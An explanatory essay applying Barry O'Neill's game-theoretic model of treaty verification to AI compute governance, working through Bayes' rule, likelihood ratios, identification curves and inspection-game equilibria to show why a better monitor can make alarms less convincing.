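# How verification strength changes trust in evidence and the likelihood of cheating

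## Bayes' rule and the decision to respond

Verification means checking whether a party that has accepted a rule follows it. In arms control, the party is usually a state and the rule limits weapons. In proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), the party is a company or state that trains large models, and the rule limits that training or requires reports on it. Verification usually produces evidence of varying strength rather than proof, and someone must then decide how to respond.

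Suppose a regulator monitors a cluster of AI chips whose owner reports every quarter how much training the cluster has done. In spring, the regulator installs a better monitor and tells the industry about it. In summer, the new monitor flags the cluster for doing more training than the owner reported, as the old monitor did a year earlier. The regulator has reason to believe the new flag more than last year's because the monitor is better, but also reason to believe it less because the owner knew about the new monitor and would have been reckless to cheat.

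Here the *developer* is the inspected party, a company or state that either complies with the rule or violates it. The *regulator* is the inspecting party, an agency, treaty body or rival state that sees the evidence and decides whether to respond. An *alarm* is a result that suggests a violation, and a *clean result* is one that suggests compliance, but neither is conclusive.

*Compute monitoring* means tracking AI chips, data centres and their workloads to learn what a developer trains or runs on them. Some monitoring relies on usage records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a cloud provider calculates a customer's total arithmetic operations by multiplying the number of chips used by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. Legal thresholds can use the same unit. A US executive order for a time required reports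 on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Other monitoring relies on sensors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) compares the operations a developer declares with the electricity its chips draw. Hidden work can only add to energy use, so the total is suspicious only if it is higher than the declared operations would require.

In a *training-run audit*, the auditor checks the records of a training run, or repeats parts of the run, and compares the outcome with what the developer declared. In the method described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier keeps timestamped fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared workloads match them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish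 checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

The *hit rate*, h, is the probability of an alarm if there is a violation. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability of an alarm if there is no violation. A regulator needs both to interpret an alarm. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, criticised the scale that American intelligence agencies used in 1979, which rated verification "high confidence" if it had at least a 90% chance of detecting violations. A monitor that always raises an alarm would get the same rating, even though its alarms would give no information about whether a violation had occurred.

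Most monitors produce a score, and the regulator chooses the cut-off at which a score counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also falsely accuses more developers. O'Neill defines a new system as better than an old one if, for every cut-off on the old system, the new system has a cut-off with a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate.

The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm, h/f, is how many times more probable an alarm is under violation than under compliance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports at least 96% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, using simulated power data and a developer who doesn't try to hide. This gives a likelihood ratio of at least 96. The rates are for five-minute stretches of data. A day has 288 of these, so a compliant developer would face almost three false alarms a day if every flagged stretch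 counted as an alarm.

The false alarm rate also depends on what compliant developers do with their chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that flags any work unlike the developer's declaration. While the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but they would be false alarms under a rule that forbids only hidden training. Kimpson writes that such an alarm, like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, starts an investigation, which may find that the operator made an honest mistake or had a legitimate reason for departing from the declaration.

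### From prior to posterior

The *prior*, p, is the probability the regulator assigns to the developer being in violation before seeing the result. The *posterior* is the probability it assigns afterward. Bayes' rule relates the two and is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

The probability that the developer violates and the monitor raises an alarm is p × h. The probability that the developer complies and the monitor raises an alarm anyway is (1 − p) × f. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a violation once an alarm has occurred:

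posterior odds = prior odds × h/f

A monitor that catches 80% of violations (h = 0.8) and raises false alarms in 5% of compliant cases (f = 0.05) has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the prior probability of a violation is 10%, the posterior odds after an alarm are 1/9 × 16, or about 1.8, which is a probability of 64%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 quarterly reports, 100 hide a violation and 900 do not. The monitor raises 80 alarms on the 100 and 45 on the 900, so 80 of the 125 alarms (64%) are correct and more than a third are false.

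For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is (1 − h)/(1 − f), here 0.21, which lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to 2.3%.

People with different priors can accept the same technical evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the developer cheated. After an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 16, an official who started at a 1% probability of cheating ends at 14%, while a colleague who started at 30% ends at 87%. O'Neill does not count such disagreement as stubbornness, since a prior may rest on real experience of the other side's aims and political culture.

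### The response threshold

Whether to act depends on both the posterior, here 64%, and what the regulator would lose by each kind of mistake. The losses below, one for each of the four possible outcomes, are measured against the better of the two actions in the same circumstances.

| | Developer violated | Developer complied |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator responds | no loss | loss A: acting against a compliant developer |
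| Regulator does not respond | loss B: letting a violation pass | no loss |

If the posterior is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × A from responding and q × B from not responding. The regulator does better by responding when q × B is larger, which happens when the posterior odds q/(1 − q) exceed the *cost ratio*, k = A/B. Odds of k correspond to a probability of k/(1 + k). This is the *response threshold*, the posterior at which the regulator is indifferent between responding and not responding.

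If both mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If halting a compliant developer's cluster is four times as bad as letting a violation pass, k is 4 and the threshold is 80%, so the 64% alarm does not justify a halt. A letter asking the developer to explain does little harm if the developer is innocent. If k for the letter is 0.05, the regulator should send it whenever the probability of a violation is above about 5%. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of increasing severity, from requests for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to temporary pauses and partial penalties. Each response has its own k, so the same alarm can justify a question without justifying a pause. They also mention that a verifier might consider 90% confidence sufficient. If the verifier responds whenever its confidence in compliance falls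 below 90%, its threshold is a 10% probability of violation, which implies that it regards a missed violation as nine times as bad as a wrongful response.

Joining the threshold to Bayes' rule gives the condition for acting on an alarm: prior odds × h/f must exceed k.

### Two effects of a better monitor

Upgrading the regulator's monitor to h = 0.9 and f = 0.02 raises the likelihood ratio from 16 to 45. If the prior stays at 10%, the probability of a violation given an alarm rises from 64% to 83%.

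However, if the developer knows about the upgrade and fears the consequences of an alarm, some violations that seemed worth the risk under the old monitor no longer will. This drop in violations, caused by the developer's expectation that the regulator will catch and penalise it, is called *deterrence*. A regulator that understands deterrence will start from a prior below 10%. Better verification therefore raises the likelihood ratio but lowers the prior odds, and the posterior odds are the product of the two.

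The question of which change is larger comes from arms control. Wittman's *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989) related changes in verification capability to changes in the likelihood of cheating. It derived several "paradoxes of information", including that inspectors will use a better technology less often. O'Neill then asked how deterrence affects the credibility of the evidence itself. During the previous decade, Reagan administration officials had demanded verification that would leave little ambiguity about Soviet compliance.

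The test follows directly from Bayes' rule. An alarm becomes less believable exactly when the prior odds fall by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio rises. In the example the likelihood ratio rises by a factor of 45/16, or 2.8, and everything turns on how far the upgrade pushes the prior down from 10%:

| Prior after the upgrade | Factor by which the prior odds fall | Posterior after an alarm |
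|---|---|---|
| 10% (nobody deterred) | 1 | 83% |
| 6% | 1.7 | 74% |
| 3.8% | 2.8 | 64%, as with the old monitor |
| 2% | 5.4 | 48% |

The comparison has to use odds rather than probabilities. The difference is slight when probabilities are small, but a drop in the prior from 50% to 25% halves the probability and cuts the odds to a third.

In the last row, the regulator is less sure that an alarm means a violation than it was with the worse monitor. But it is hardly worse off, because violations have dropped from 100 to 20 per 1,000 reports, and the number missed has dropped from 20 to 2. The probability of a violation after a clean result also falls, from 2.3% to 0.2%, both because the better monitor makes a clean result stronger evidence of compliance and because deterrence makes compliance more likely to begin with.

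If the regulator keeps the upgrade secret, or the developer will violate whatever the risk, the upgrade does not deter cheating. The prior probability of a violation then stays the same, and an alarm is more convincing than it was before the upgrade. O'Neill calls ignoring the other side's reaction "myopic thinking".

An alarm can also lose credibility without any deterrence. A regulator might use a better sensor to lower its cut-off and miss almost no cheating, moving to h = 0.98 and f = 0.10. The likelihood ratio then falls from 16 to 9.8, and with the prior still at 10%, the probability of cheating given an alarm is 52%. So a sensor that is better by O'Neill's definition does not guarantee a higher ratio. The ratio is certain to rise only if the regulator sets the cut-off so that h goes up and f goes down.

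### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

The regulator cannot look up the new prior, as the table assumes. Suppose both mistakes are equally bad, so that the threshold for responding is 50%. With a prior of 2%, an alarm raises the probability of a violation to only 48%, and the regulator would not respond. Developers who can do the same arithmetic would see that alarms no longer have consequences, and the upgrade would stop deterring them. More developers would then violate, the prior would rise, and alarms would be worth acting on again. O'Neill concludes that a government cannot take its prior as given, because the prior depends on the other side's choice, which depends on how the government will treat the evidence.

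Game theory handles such circles by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Suppose a bus ticket costs $3 and a passenger caught without one pays a $60 fine instead. The company keeps the fine, but each check costs it $2 in staff time. If the company checks everybody, nobody rides free, so it would save money by stopping the checks. If it checks nobody, everybody rides free, so it would gain by starting them.

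Neither extreme can last, but a pair of frequencies can. If the company checks one passenger in twenty, riding free costs $3 on average, the same as a ticket, so the passenger has no reason to prefer either. If one passenger in thirty rides free, a check brings in $2 on average, which is what it costs, so the company has no reason to check more or less. Both sides are using a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent, so the company's costs determine how many passengers ride free, and the passengers' costs determine how often the company checks.

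*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) calls models of this kind inspection games. In them, an inspector checks a party that may have an interest in breaking its obligations and, if it does, will break them strategically. In the AI case, the developer chooses whether to violate, and the regulator, having seen an alarm, chooses whether to respond. The developer's choice can look random to outsiders even if the developer does not randomize. In O'Neill's version, the inspected party knows how strongly it is tempted and the inspecting party does not, so the prior is the probability that the temptation is strong enough to make a violation worth the risk. The model derives this prior from the hit rate, the false alarm rate and both sides' stakes.

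## Why an alarm from a better system can be less convincing

Earlier game models of verification, including Wittman's, usually gave the inspector a single indicator of guilt or innocence. O'Neill let the evidence vary in strength, so his regulator must also decide how much of it to require before responding. He also derived the probability of cheating from what each side stands to gain or lose, as game theorists do. Around 1960, strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg had instead assumed probabilities for the adversary's moves and calculated the best choices against them, as O'Neill (1990) recounts in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*.

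### Moves and payoffs

The 1991 model has one developer and one regulator, and events run in this order:

1. The developer learns how much it would gain from a violation that goes unanswered.
2. It decides whether to violate.
3. The regulator, which does not know that decision, sets the strength of evidence above which it will respond.
4. It examines the evidence and responds or does not.
5. Both sides receive their payoffs.

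In O'Neill's model, the developer cannot commit a minor violation, and the regulator can respond only with an accusation that ends the agreement, without sending a letter first. He kept the model this simple to show how the decisions are connected, not to predict numbers.

He assumes that the regulator likes undisturbed compliance best and a secret violation least, with both kinds of accusation in between. The developer likes an unanswered violation best and an accusation after a violation least. For his main example he uses these payoffs:

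| | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies, regulator does not respond | 1 | 0 |
| Developer complies, regulator responds | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates, regulator responds | 0 | −1 |
| Developer violates, regulator does not respond | −1 | G, between 0 and 1 |

The developer and the regulator both know everything in the table, except that only the developer knows G, its gain from getting away with a violation. The regulator considers every value of G between 0 and 1 equally likely.

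Let v be the probability that a violation draws a response. The developer expects (1 − v) × G − v from violating and 0 from complying, so it should violate if G is above a cutoff of v/(1 − v). If a third of violations draw a response, the cutoff is 0.5, and the regulator should put the probability of a violation at 50%, because half of the possible values of G lie above the cutoff. If two fifths of violations draw a response, the cutoff is 0.67 and the probability is 33%.

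In this example, a false accusation does not harm the developer. If it did, false alarms would weaken deterrence, because a developer that might be accused even if it complies has less reason to comply.

The regulator loses 1 if it accuses a compliant developer (0 instead of 1) and 1 if it lets a violation pass (−1 instead of 0), so the cost ratio k is 1 and the response threshold is 50%.

### The identification curve

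How much evidence the regulator should require depends on what its verification system can deliver. O'Neill describes a system by its *identification curve*, which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, and each point corresponds to one threshold of evidence for responding. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the regulator never responds and both rates are zero, to the top right, where it always responds and both are 100%.

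A worthless system's curve is the diagonal, because its alarms are equally likely whether or not there is a violation. A perfect system's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of evidence right at the cut-off. Suppose the regulator lowers its cut-off slightly. The additional alarms all come from evidence in the narrow band between the old cut-off and the new one. The hit rate rises by the probability that a violation produces evidence in that band, and the false alarm rate rises by the probability that compliance does. The slope is the first increase divided by the second. The curve gets flatter toward the right because each lowering of the cut-off admits weaker evidence.

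The likelihood ratio of alarms in general, h/f, is usually higher than the slope at the cut-off, because alarms include overwhelming evidence as well as evidence that barely qualifies.

The regulator should lower its cut-off until the weakest evidence it acts on only just justifies a response:

prior odds × slope = k

If k is 1 and the prior is 10%, the regulator should act on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 or more. If the prior is 5%, the threshold rises to 19. A regulator that expects less cheating therefore needs stronger evidence to act, even with the same sensors and the same view of the stakes.

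This gives the best cut-off for any amount of cheating, and the developer's rule gives the amount of cheating for any cut-off. In equilibrium, both hold. The regulator responds more readily when it expects more cheating, and the developer cheats less when the regulator responds more readily. One relation therefore rises while the other falls, and O'Neill proves that for a smooth curve they meet at exactly one point.

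Officials who disagree about the developer's intentions, or about the harm of a false accusation, can still agree on the curve and only choose different points on it. For seismic monitoring of nuclear tests, analysts can draw the curve from records of real explosions and earthquakes. O'Neill warns that nobody tried to conceal those explosions, so a realistic curve would also need a physical model of evasion. The detection rates for AI training in simulated power data have the same limitation, since they assume a developer who does not try to hide. O'Neill thinks the curves may be more useful for clarifying ideas than for making real decisions when the evidence comes from many sources and partly from human judgement.

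On the graph, one system is better than another if its curve lies entirely above and to the left of the other's. This agrees with a standard definition from statistics, named after David Blackwell, which says that one test is more informative than another if adding random errors to the first test's results can reproduce the second's. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that when there are only two possibilities to tell apart, a test whose curve is nowhere lower is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) adds that the curve is equivalent to Blackwell's own description of a test, which supports O'Neill's claim that the curve contains everything a user needs to know about the test's quality.

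A more informative test never leaves a decision-maker with a fixed prior worse off, because they could always add the old test's errors back into the results. But a regulator's prior changes when the developer learns about the new test.

### The main example

O'Neill compares two indicators, each of which gives either an alarm or a clean result. The original has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%, while the improved one has a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The improved indicator is better in Blackwell's sense because randomly keeping 34% of its alarms and turning 18% of its clean results into alarms would reproduce the original indicator.

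If the regulator uses the original indicator and responds to every alarm but no clean results, a violation draws a response 30% of the time. The developer's cutoff is then 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the probability of cheating is 57%. Cheating is so likely and the indicator so weak that the probability of a violation is still 54% after a clean result, and the regulator would do better to respond to clean results too. But if it always did, every violation would draw a response and nobody would cheat. In equilibrium, the regulator responds to all alarms and to a randomly chosen 2.6% of clean results. This raises the cutoff to 0.467, just enough to lower the probability of a violation after a clean result to 50%, where the regulator is indifferent between responding and not responding.

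With the improved indicator, if the regulator responded to every alarm, its responses would cover 76% of violations. A developer would then cheat only if its gain were above 3.2. No gain is higher than 1, so nobody would cheat, every alarm would be false, and the regulator would have no reason to respond. In equilibrium, the regulator responds to 62% of alarms and to no clean results. It therefore responds to 47% of violations, up from 32%, and the gain above which a developer cheats rises to 0.884.

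| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Probability of a violation before any result | 53% | 12% |
| Prior odds | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| Probability of a violation after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation after a clean result | 50% | 3% |

The likelihood ratio rises by a factor of 5.1, but the prior odds fall by a factor of 8.7, so the posterior odds fall from 1.7:1 to 1:1. After an alarm from the improved indicator, the regulator considers a violation and a false alarm equally likely.

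This 50% is the response threshold. Deterrence cannot push the probability below it in this example, because the regulator would then ignore alarms and cheating would return.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers with different gains from cheating, 533 violate under the original indicator. It raises 253 alarms, of which 160 are correct, and gives 747 clean results, half of which miss a violation. Under the improved indicator, 116 violate. It raises 177 alarms, half of them correct, and gives 823 clean results, of which only 28 miss a violation. The regulator also makes fewer mistakes, with unanswered violations dropping from 364 to 62 and accusations against compliant developers from 103 to 55.

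The regulator is plainly better off with the improved indicator, although O'Neill's table understates the gain. It gives the regulator's expected payoff as 0.727 with the original indicator and 0.891 with the improved one, but the payoffs he states yield 0 and 0.77. He would get his figures only if an unanswered violation counted as +1 for the regulator instead of −1, which would contradict his assumption that it is the regulator's worst outcome. The probabilities in his table are consistent with −1, so the error seems limited to the expected payoffs.

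### Ambiguity and ambivalence

O'Neill was responding to American officials who judged verification by how much certainty it would give them. Eugene Rostow, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1981 that the administration would seek provisions to limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations. A presidential commission on long-term strategy later asked that evidence of major violations be clear enough for the government to decide on a response.

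O'Neill uses *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty about what to believe, which is greatest when the probability of a violation is 50%. He uses *ambivalence* to mean uncertainty about what to do, which is greatest when that probability is at the threshold for responding. The two often differ. Suppose a regulator should ask for an explanation whenever the probability of a violation is above 5%. An alarm that leaves the probability at 50% is as ambiguous as possible, but the regulator has no doubt that it should ask.

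In the main example, ambiguity and ambivalence coincide because the threshold is 50%, and the improved indicator increases both after an alarm. With the original indicator, the decision after an alarm is fairly easy because responding gives the regulator 0 and not responding gives it −0.26 on average. (O'Neill prints the second figure as 0.132, which would make not responding the better choice and contradict his conclusion.) With the improved indicator, both choices are worth exactly 0.

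O'Neill concludes that unambiguous evidence is the wrong goal. A good verification system makes a response likely if there is a violation and unlikely if there is none, with the balance set by the user's values, but it need not make the government's decision easy. He prefers the standard of the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations, that verification should allow a timely response to militarily significant cheating, because it concerned the consequences rather than the government's state of mind.

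His argument is strongest against judging a system by its alarms alone. The improved indicator reduces uncertainty overall. A regulator that always guessed the more likely answer would be wrong about 47% of developers with the original indicator and about 12% with the improved one. Doubt remains after 177 alarms with the improved indicator, compared with all 1,000 results with the original. An official who wanted less ambiguity on average would therefore be right to choose the improved indicator. But ministers and newspapers hear about the cases that raised an alarm, and an official who looked only at those would wrongly choose the original.

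O'Neill also mentions less surprising reasons why better verification may not end ambiguity. Better surveillance can reveal smaller discrepancies, so a government that once argued about the number of missiles now argues about their details. Improved verification may also lead governments to sign broader treaties that are harder to check. In both cases, the remaining doubts are about different or additional matters. His example is a more serious challenge to the officials' position because the rule and the violation stay the same and only the quality of the test changes.

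### What the result requires

An alarm becomes less convincing only if the developer knows about the improvement. If the regulator secretly replaced the original indicator, the developer would keep its old cutoff and the probability of cheating would stay at 53%. The probability that an alarm meant a violation would then rise from 63% to 90%, whereas announcing the change would lower it to 50%.

The regulator has to consider the developer's reaction too. A regulator that announced the improvement but kept its old prior would also believe its alarms with 90% confidence, even though half of them would be false. The error would come entirely from the prior, since the indicator would be working as specified. This is the practical danger in what O'Neill calls myopic thinking.

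The developer must also estimate, at least roughly, how likely a violation is to draw a response, which depends on both the indicator and how often the regulator acts on alarms. In O'Neill's model, the developer knows the regulator's payoffs and calculates this likelihood exactly. A real developer might know that a new monitor exists but badly misjudge its hit rate. If it underestimates the risk of a response, it will cheat more than the model implies, and alarms will be more credible.

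Finally, the developer must be violating by choice rather than by accident, and it must be deterrable. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) considers three types of treaty partner. A violator always cheats, a complier never does, and a deterrable partner cheats unless the risk of being caught is high enough. The inspecting side knows only the probability of each type. Unlike O'Neill's regulator, it fixes its cut-off in advance and keeps to it.

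Suppose there are no committed violators, and that a cut-off strict enough to deter cheating leads to accusations against 20% of compliant partners. The inspecting side's payoff is 1 for undisturbed compliance, 0.5 for a false accusation and 0 for an unanswered violation. False accusations then lower its average payoff by 0.1. Without verification, a deterrable partner would cheat, and the inspecting side would lose 1. Deterrence therefore raises its average payoff only if the probability that the partner is deterrable is above 10%.

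With all three types, Weissenberger finds the same pattern. If a deterrable partner is likely enough, the inspecting side should set its cut-off to deter cheating. Otherwise it should give up on deterrence and treat the probability of cheating as fixed, in which case a higher likelihood ratio always makes an alarm more convincing.

O'Neill's result reverses if enough developers who would violate whatever the risk are added to his example. If 20% of developers were such committed violators, no indicator could bring the prior probability of a violation below 20%. An alarm from the improved indicator would then mean a violation with 66% probability, compared with 63% for the original. The two alarms are equally convincing when committed violators make up about 18% of developers.

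The effect can also disappear or reverse if some developers would comply under any system. Alarms from O'Neill's original indicator are so convincing partly because more than half of the developers are cheating, which would be a remarkable failure for an agreement. If between 30% and 60% of developers were committed compliers and the rest had the same range of gains as before, an alarm from either the original or the improved indicator would mean a violation with 50% probability in equilibrium. If 70% were committed compliers, an alarm from the original indicator would mean a violation with only 39% probability, even with all the others cheating, and the improvement would raise this to 50%.

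The shape of the identification curve also matters. O'Neill calls two-result indicators unrealistic, but he chose them because they make calculation easy and can show that something is possible in principle. All alarms from such an indicator are equally strong, so a regulator that is indifferent about one is indifferent about all. With a graded score, the regulator is indifferent only about evidence at its cut-off, and most alarms are stronger than that.

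Take a monitor whose hit rate is the square root of its false alarm rate at every cut-off, and a better one whose hit rate is the fourth root. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first catches 10% of violations and the second 32%. With the payoffs of the main example, the equilibrium looks like this:

| | Square-root monitor | Fourth-root monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation before any result | 42% | 24% |
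| Hit rate at the regulator's cut-off | 37% | 43% |
| False alarm rate at the regulator's cut-off | 13% | 3% |
| Probability of a violation after an alarm | 67% | 80% |

The better monitor deters a good deal of cheating, but its alarms are nevertheless more convincing, because the likelihood ratio rises by a factor of 4.6 while the prior odds of cheating fall by a factor of only 2.3. O'Neill's example proves that a better system can make alarms less convincing, but it gives no reason to expect this from every upgrade. A regulator with a graded monitor would have to work out the equilibrium for its own monitor's curve. A better system does not always reduce cheating either. In O'Neill's second example, a better indicator leads to slightly more of it.

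### When cheating becomes more costly

The prior also depends on things other than verification. O'Neill asks what happens if cheating becomes more expensive for reasons unrelated to how good the verification is, a question he takes from the debate over a 1979 satellite sighting of a possible nuclear test above rough seas. Such a difficult site makes a test less likely, but a state might choose it for that reason, expecting that nobody would believe the evidence. For an AI developer, the extra expense might come from having to spread a hidden training run over many small sites.

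In the model, the developer incurs the extra cost whenever it violates, whether or not the regulator responds. O'Neill concludes in the main text that the developer will be less likely to cheat and that the regulator will demand more evidence. In the appendix, he reaches the same conclusion about cheating but says that the regulator will accept less evidence.

The main text is right. The appendix represents the regulator's strategy by its false alarm rate, and the algebra shows this rate falling as cheating becomes more costly. O'Neill apparently read a lower rate as a lower standard of evidence, but a regulator with a lower false alarm rate requires stronger evidence. He may have had doubts, because the last page of the working paper still contains his reminder to check whether the appendix really answers the ocean question.

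Under the square-root monitor, the probability of a violation falls from 42% to 35% if cheating reduces the violator's payoff by an extra 0.2, a fifth of the largest possible gain. The regulator then requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1.84 before it responds, up from 1.37. It therefore responds to 27% of violations instead of 37%, and to 7% of compliant cases instead of 13%.

Both sides of the argument about rough seas are partly right, because the extra cost discourages cheating but the regulator's greater caution makes cheating safer. When the identification curve is smooth, the deterrent effect is stronger, so the regulator should find the same evidence less convincing than before.

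O'Neill states this conclusion for all identification curves that meet his assumptions, but his proof assumes a smooth curve that keeps getting flatter, which his own two-result indicators do not have. With the improved indicator, an extra cost of 0.2 leaves the probability of cheating at 11.6%. The regulator is indifferent between responding to an alarm and ignoring it only at that probability, so it responds to 48% of alarms instead of 62%, which makes cheating as attractive as it was before the extra cost.

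## When the regulator stops acting on every alarm

In O'Neill's main example, the upgrade made each alarm less convincing and led the regulator to act on only 62% of alarms instead of all of them. But a regulator may find alarms less convincing than under the old monitor and still be right to act on every one. It should stop doing so only when deterrence has left so few violators that acting on every alarm would do more harm than good.

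### Three cases

The regulator sees one of two test results, an alarm or a clean result, and compares the posterior odds with its cost ratio k. An alarm multiplies the prior odds by h/f and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). The second factor is smaller for any informative test, so the regulator will never respond to clean results while ignoring alarms. In O'Neill's model, as with the bus company's ticket checks, neither ignoring every result nor responding to every result can last, which leaves three cases.

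In case A, the regulator responds to some alarms and to no clean results. It treats identical alarms differently, which makes sense only if it is indifferent between responding and not responding. The posterior odds after an alarm must then equal k, and dividing by the likelihood ratio gives the amount of cheating:

prior odds = k × f/h

The posterior after an alarm equals the response threshold however good the monitor is, so a better monitor reduces cheating without making alarms more convincing. The formula for the cheating rate does not include the developer's gains or penalties, which instead determine how many alarms the regulator has to act on to keep cheating at this level.

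In case B, the regulator responds to every alarm and to no clean results. A violation then draws a response with probability h, and the prior is the share of developers who still find the risk worth taking. The regulator has no reason to change its behaviour as long as

k × f/h < prior odds < k × (1 − f)/(1 − h)

Below the lower limit, an alarm does not justify a response, and above the upper limit, even a clean result justifies one. Between the limits, a better monitor may deter so much cheating that alarms become less credible, but the regulator should still act on every alarm.

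In case C, the regulator responds to every alarm and to some clean results. It is now indifferent after a clean result, so

prior odds = k × (1 − f)/(1 − h)

The original indicator in the main example belongs here, and its prior odds of 1.14 are 0.8/0.7.

### How the response changes as the hit rate rises

The figures in the next table come from solving O'Neill's model for six monitors, each with a 10% false alarm rate, using the payoffs from the main example. O'Neill did not calculate them; he compared indicators only in pairs.

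| Hit rate | Developers who cheat | Posterior after an alarm | Alarms that draw a response | Posterior after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 46% | 75% | 100% | 38% |
| 40% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 25% |
| 45% | 18% | 50% | 100% | 12% |
| 60% | 14% | 50% | 77% | 7% |
| 76% | 12% | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 53% | 1% |

Up to a hit rate of 45%, deterrence makes alarms less credible, but the regulator still acts on all of them. An alarm from the 40% monitor is weaker evidence than one from the 35% monitor, but it still means a violation in two cases out of three, and the regulator needs only one in two to act. Suppose the regulator reasoned that developers had become more honest and ignored a quarter of its alarms. Violations would then draw a response only 30% of the time, and 57% of developers would cheat. An alarm would mean a violation with 84% probability, so the regulator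 would have done better to act on the alarms it ignored.

The regulator stops acting on every alarm at 45% because cheating disappears as the hit rate approaches one half. In the main example, the developer loses 1 if a violation draws a response and gains at most 1 if it does not, so no developer would cheat if half of all violations drew a response. A regulator that acts on every alarm gets closer to this point as its monitor improves, so the number of violators falls toward zero while the number of false alarms slowly rises.

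The algebra is short. If every alarm draws a response, developers cheat when their gain exceeds h/(1 − h), so the odds of cheating are (1 − 2h)/h. Multiplying by h/f gives the posterior odds after an alarm:

posterior odds = (1 − 2h)/f

With f = 0.10, these odds are 2 at a hit rate of 40% and 1 at 45%. In a group of 1,000 developers, the 45% monitor raises 82 correct alarms and 82 false ones. If the regulator also acted on every alarm from a 46% monitor, 68 alarms would be correct and 85 false, so it would do better to ignore them. In general, the turning point is a hit rate of h = (1 − kf)/2. The 2 comes from setting the penalty equal to the greatest possible gain, so a different penalty would move the turning point.

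Once the monitor's hit rate exceeds 45%, the regulator responds to a smaller share of alarms as the monitor improves. Raising the hit rate from 45% to 90% increases the share of violations that draw a response only from 45% to 47%. The improvement mostly benefits compliant developers, whose risk of a wrongful accusation falls from 10% to 5%. Cheating also falls, but much more slowly than it does below that level. Raising the hit rate from 40% to 45% reduces cheating by 15 percentage points, and raising it from 45% to 90% reduces cheating by another 8.

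A regulator in this position would gain more from a lower false alarm rate (f) than from a higher hit rate (h). Under the formula for case A, halving f or doubling h halves the odds of cheating, but h cannot exceed 100%. Starting from the improved indicator (h = 0.76, f = 0.10), a perfect hit rate would reduce cheating from 12% to 9%, whereas a false alarm rate of 1% would reduce it to 1.3%. In both cases, the probability that an alarm indicates a violation would still be 50%.

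The developer only has to expect the regulator to act on about 62% of identical alarms, and disagreement among officials can create that expectation just as a coin toss can. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) describes an experiment in which Sarah McCabe and Robert Purves had shadow juries sit in on trials in three British courts. In 7 of the 28 usable cases, the shadow jury and the real jury reached different verdicts on the same evidence. A defendant who didn't know which jury would hear the case could reasonably treat the verdict as partly random.

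The exact figure of 62% is harder to defend. With the improved indicator, the cheating rate would be 16% if the regulator acted on 60% of alarms, and 2% if it acted on 65%. No real regulator could control its response rate that precisely, and developers couldn't estimate it that precisely, so the 62% can be at most a long-run average. The regulator would be much better off acting on 65% of alarms, but each alarm would then have only a 16% chance of reflecting a violation, and the regulator wouldn't act on it without a rule fixed in advance.

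### When a better indicator leads to more cheating

O'Neill's second example compares an indicator with a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 20% with a better one whose rates are 46% and 10%. The improvement raises cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%.

His printed figures imply a cost ratio of 0.1, which means this regulator considers an unanswered violation ten times as bad as a false accusation and responds whenever the probability of a violation is above 9%. Even a clean result from the original indicator does not fully reassure it, which puts it in case C. The formula gives prior odds of 0.1 × 0.80/0.56, or 1 to 7, for the original indicator, and 0.1 × 0.90/0.54, or 1 to 6, for the improved one. As probabilities, these are the 12.5% and 14.3% in his table.

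Cheating increases because the regulator responds to fewer clean results. A clean result multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.70 with the original indicator and by 0.60 with the improved one. Because clean results are now more reassuring, the regulator responds to only 0.3% of them, down from 4.8%. Some of the responses it dropped used to reach violators the indicator had missed. The improved indicator catches slightly more violators, but the share of violations that draw a response still falls from 46.7% to 46.2%, and a few more developers cheat.

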